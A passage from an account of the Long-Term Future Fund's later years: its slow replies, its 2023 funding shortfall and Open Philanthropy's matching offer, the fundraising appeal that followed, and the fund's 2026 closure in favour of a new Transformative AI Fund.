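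The LTFF's data on applicants is consistent with this description but doesn't prove it. Of roughly 200 applications that one manager looked at, 50 to 60% came from people who had heard of the fund through the effective altruism community. With that pool, the fund would support many insiders even if its managers were perfectly fair. If the former manager was right, though, many of the Future Fund's grantees would have had an advantage over strangers because they came from the same circles.

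The former manager wanted the fund to hire people with more time and less expertise. Bergal was sceptical. In her experience, weaker evaluators sometimes wanted to reject an excellent project or missed a reason why a grant could do harm. She often couldn't tell from their summaries whether this had happened, so she read the whole application herself, which took up the time the extra person was supposed to save. She was fairly confident that a lower hiring bar would lead to worse grants, but less sure how much worse, or whether faster answers would be worth it.

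One reader wondered why hiring was so hard when the Future Fund had found well over a hundred regrantors. Bergal replied that regrantors choose the grants that excite them, in their own time, while an LTFF manager has to work through whatever applications arrive. Gleave, for example, had left the LTFF but was a regrantor at Manifund, a newer funding platform.

Bergal viewed the fund positively overall. It had been among the first to make small grants to individuals, and would consider almost any project at any time. She was proud of its grants to SERI MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, and to the forecasting site Manifold Markets, among others. She mostly criticized how the fund treated applicants, and saw no particular reason to think its grant decisions had got worse. But she described a change from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". With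 less discussion, a manager's mistakes would have been harder to notice.

### The fund runs short of money

By mid-2023 the LTFF was short of money as well as time. It had spent about $1 million a month that spring, and on 3 July it had $992,871 in reserve. Bergal estimated that the higher bar the fund set at the end of 2022 would have ruled out 28% of the grants it made earlier that year.

In early August, she announced that the fund had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its funding bar until it knew how much money it would have. A reader asked whether the fund had told the people affected, because an applicant they had just spoken to had known nothing about it. Another person had applied at the end of April, emailed twice in four months and heard nothing. Someone from the fund apologised for missing those emails and said that a message explaining the situation should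 have just arrived. They didn't say whether the fund had told everyone else.

The shortage of money also made the delays worse. Some applications were now waiting for donations or for another funder to consider them, and Zhang was putting fundraising ahead of replying to applicants.

FTX's collapse was only one reason for the shortage. It had left other organisations competing for the same donors, some of whom had less to give because technology shares and cryptocurrencies had done badly. Demand had also grown, as many SERI MATS participants were asking for money to continue their research. Open Philanthropy, which had provided 40 to 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022, was changing how it gave.

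EA Funds announced that Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grants with a six-month match. It would add $2 to every $1 that other donors gave, up to $3.5 million for each of the LTFF and the EAIF. Bergal would step down as the LTFF's chair by the end of October, and Max Daniel was leaving as chair of the EAIF. Parikh wrote that he and Open Philanthropy had both become keener on an independent EA Funds since the Future Fund shut down. They hoped independence would make small projects less reliant on a single funder and more willing to disagree with it. Some fund managers had also been giving Open Philanthropy's views more weight than Parikh or his contact there thought necessary. Independence made sense after the field lost one of its two big donors, but it ended the LTFF's guaranteed income when the fund most needed it.

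Zhang, who posts on the forum as Linch (2023), published an appeal with Parikh at the end of August. The LTFF wanted $6.2 million for the next six months, with $1 million a month for grants and $200,000 towards running costs. They expected about $700,000 in ordinary donations, which Open Philanthropy's match would turn into $2.1 million. To fill the remaining gap of $4.1 million, they asked donors for another $2 million, roughly the first half of which Open Philanthropy would match before reaching its limit. Habryka thought the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker, but he had reservations about the fund and was unsure of the value of funding beyond about $2 million.

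By 13 September donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. Linch wrote that the fund was no longer very short of money for the next six months, though the $3.3 million would cover only about $550,000 a month. The LTFF reached the limit of the match on 21 December, so donors must have given at least $1.75 million, for a total of at least $5.25 million with the match, or about 85% of the target. By then the EAIF had used only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million in matching funds.

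### The end of the fund

In October 2023 the LTFF advertised for a full-time chair at a salary of $120,000 to $240,000. The fund's median reply time was then 28 days, almost the same as under Bergal, and some replies still took much longer. In spring 2026 EA Funds was again looking for full-time leadership for the fund and admitted that some applicants had "waited too long for decisions".

In the meantime, the fund had partly reversed Bergal's biggest change. For the first quarter of 2025, it tried returning to a grant round, with applications due by 15 February and answers by 31 March. It hoped this would make reply times more predictable and help it compare projects. People could still apply at other times, but urgent requests outside the round had to meet a substantially higher standard.

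A second pause soon followed, when EA Funds stopped due diligence and payments on new grants from 1 June to 31 July while it left Effective Ventures and merged back into the Centre for Effective Altruism (EA Funds, 2025). Managers kept evaluating applications. Unlike the pause in late 2022, this one had a public announcement, fixed dates and advice on how to get paid before it began. Afterwards, EA Funds said on its website that the LTFF and the EAIF were prioritising registered charities for operational reasons, and that everyone else should allow extra time. Those told to allow extra time included the individual researchers whom the LTFF had specialised in funding.

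On 11 August 2026 Parikh announced that he and the other managers were stepping back and closing the fund. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, he gave several reasons, speaking for himself. Many other funders now made grants for AI safety, which few had done when the LTFF began in 2017. The managers had other work that seemed more valuable. Many of the grants he was most excited about, such as those to individuals, companies and projects close to policy, created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and he had found himself avoiding some of them. He didn't give FTX or the 2022 offer as a reason.

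He also questioned whether the field most needed more hours of evaluation. He argued that full-time grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing research, so they find it hard to develop the deep knowledge needed to back a good but unpopular idea. EA Funds' new leadership had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same history, pointing to its Animal Welfare Fund, which went from raising about $3 million a year to $10 million after it got a full-time head. Both sides may be right, since a fund needs experts for unusual applications as well as prompt answers to small ones. Parikh accepted that full-time staff were better at handling many small grants.

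The LTFF had made more than 820 grants over its lifetime, worth just under $35 million. About a third of that money went out between January 2022 and April 2023, a period that included the collapse. About $2.8 million of the fund's remaining money was to go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka had started. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, the managers intended to allocate the final balance in late 2026.

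The remaining $0.9 million or so was to help start the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched on the same day with a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. The new fund takes applications at any time and typically makes grants of less than $150,000, mostly for work on AI safety and governance. Lundin's team has made quick, reliable replies a top priority, but declined to promise a reply time until it was sure it could keep to one.
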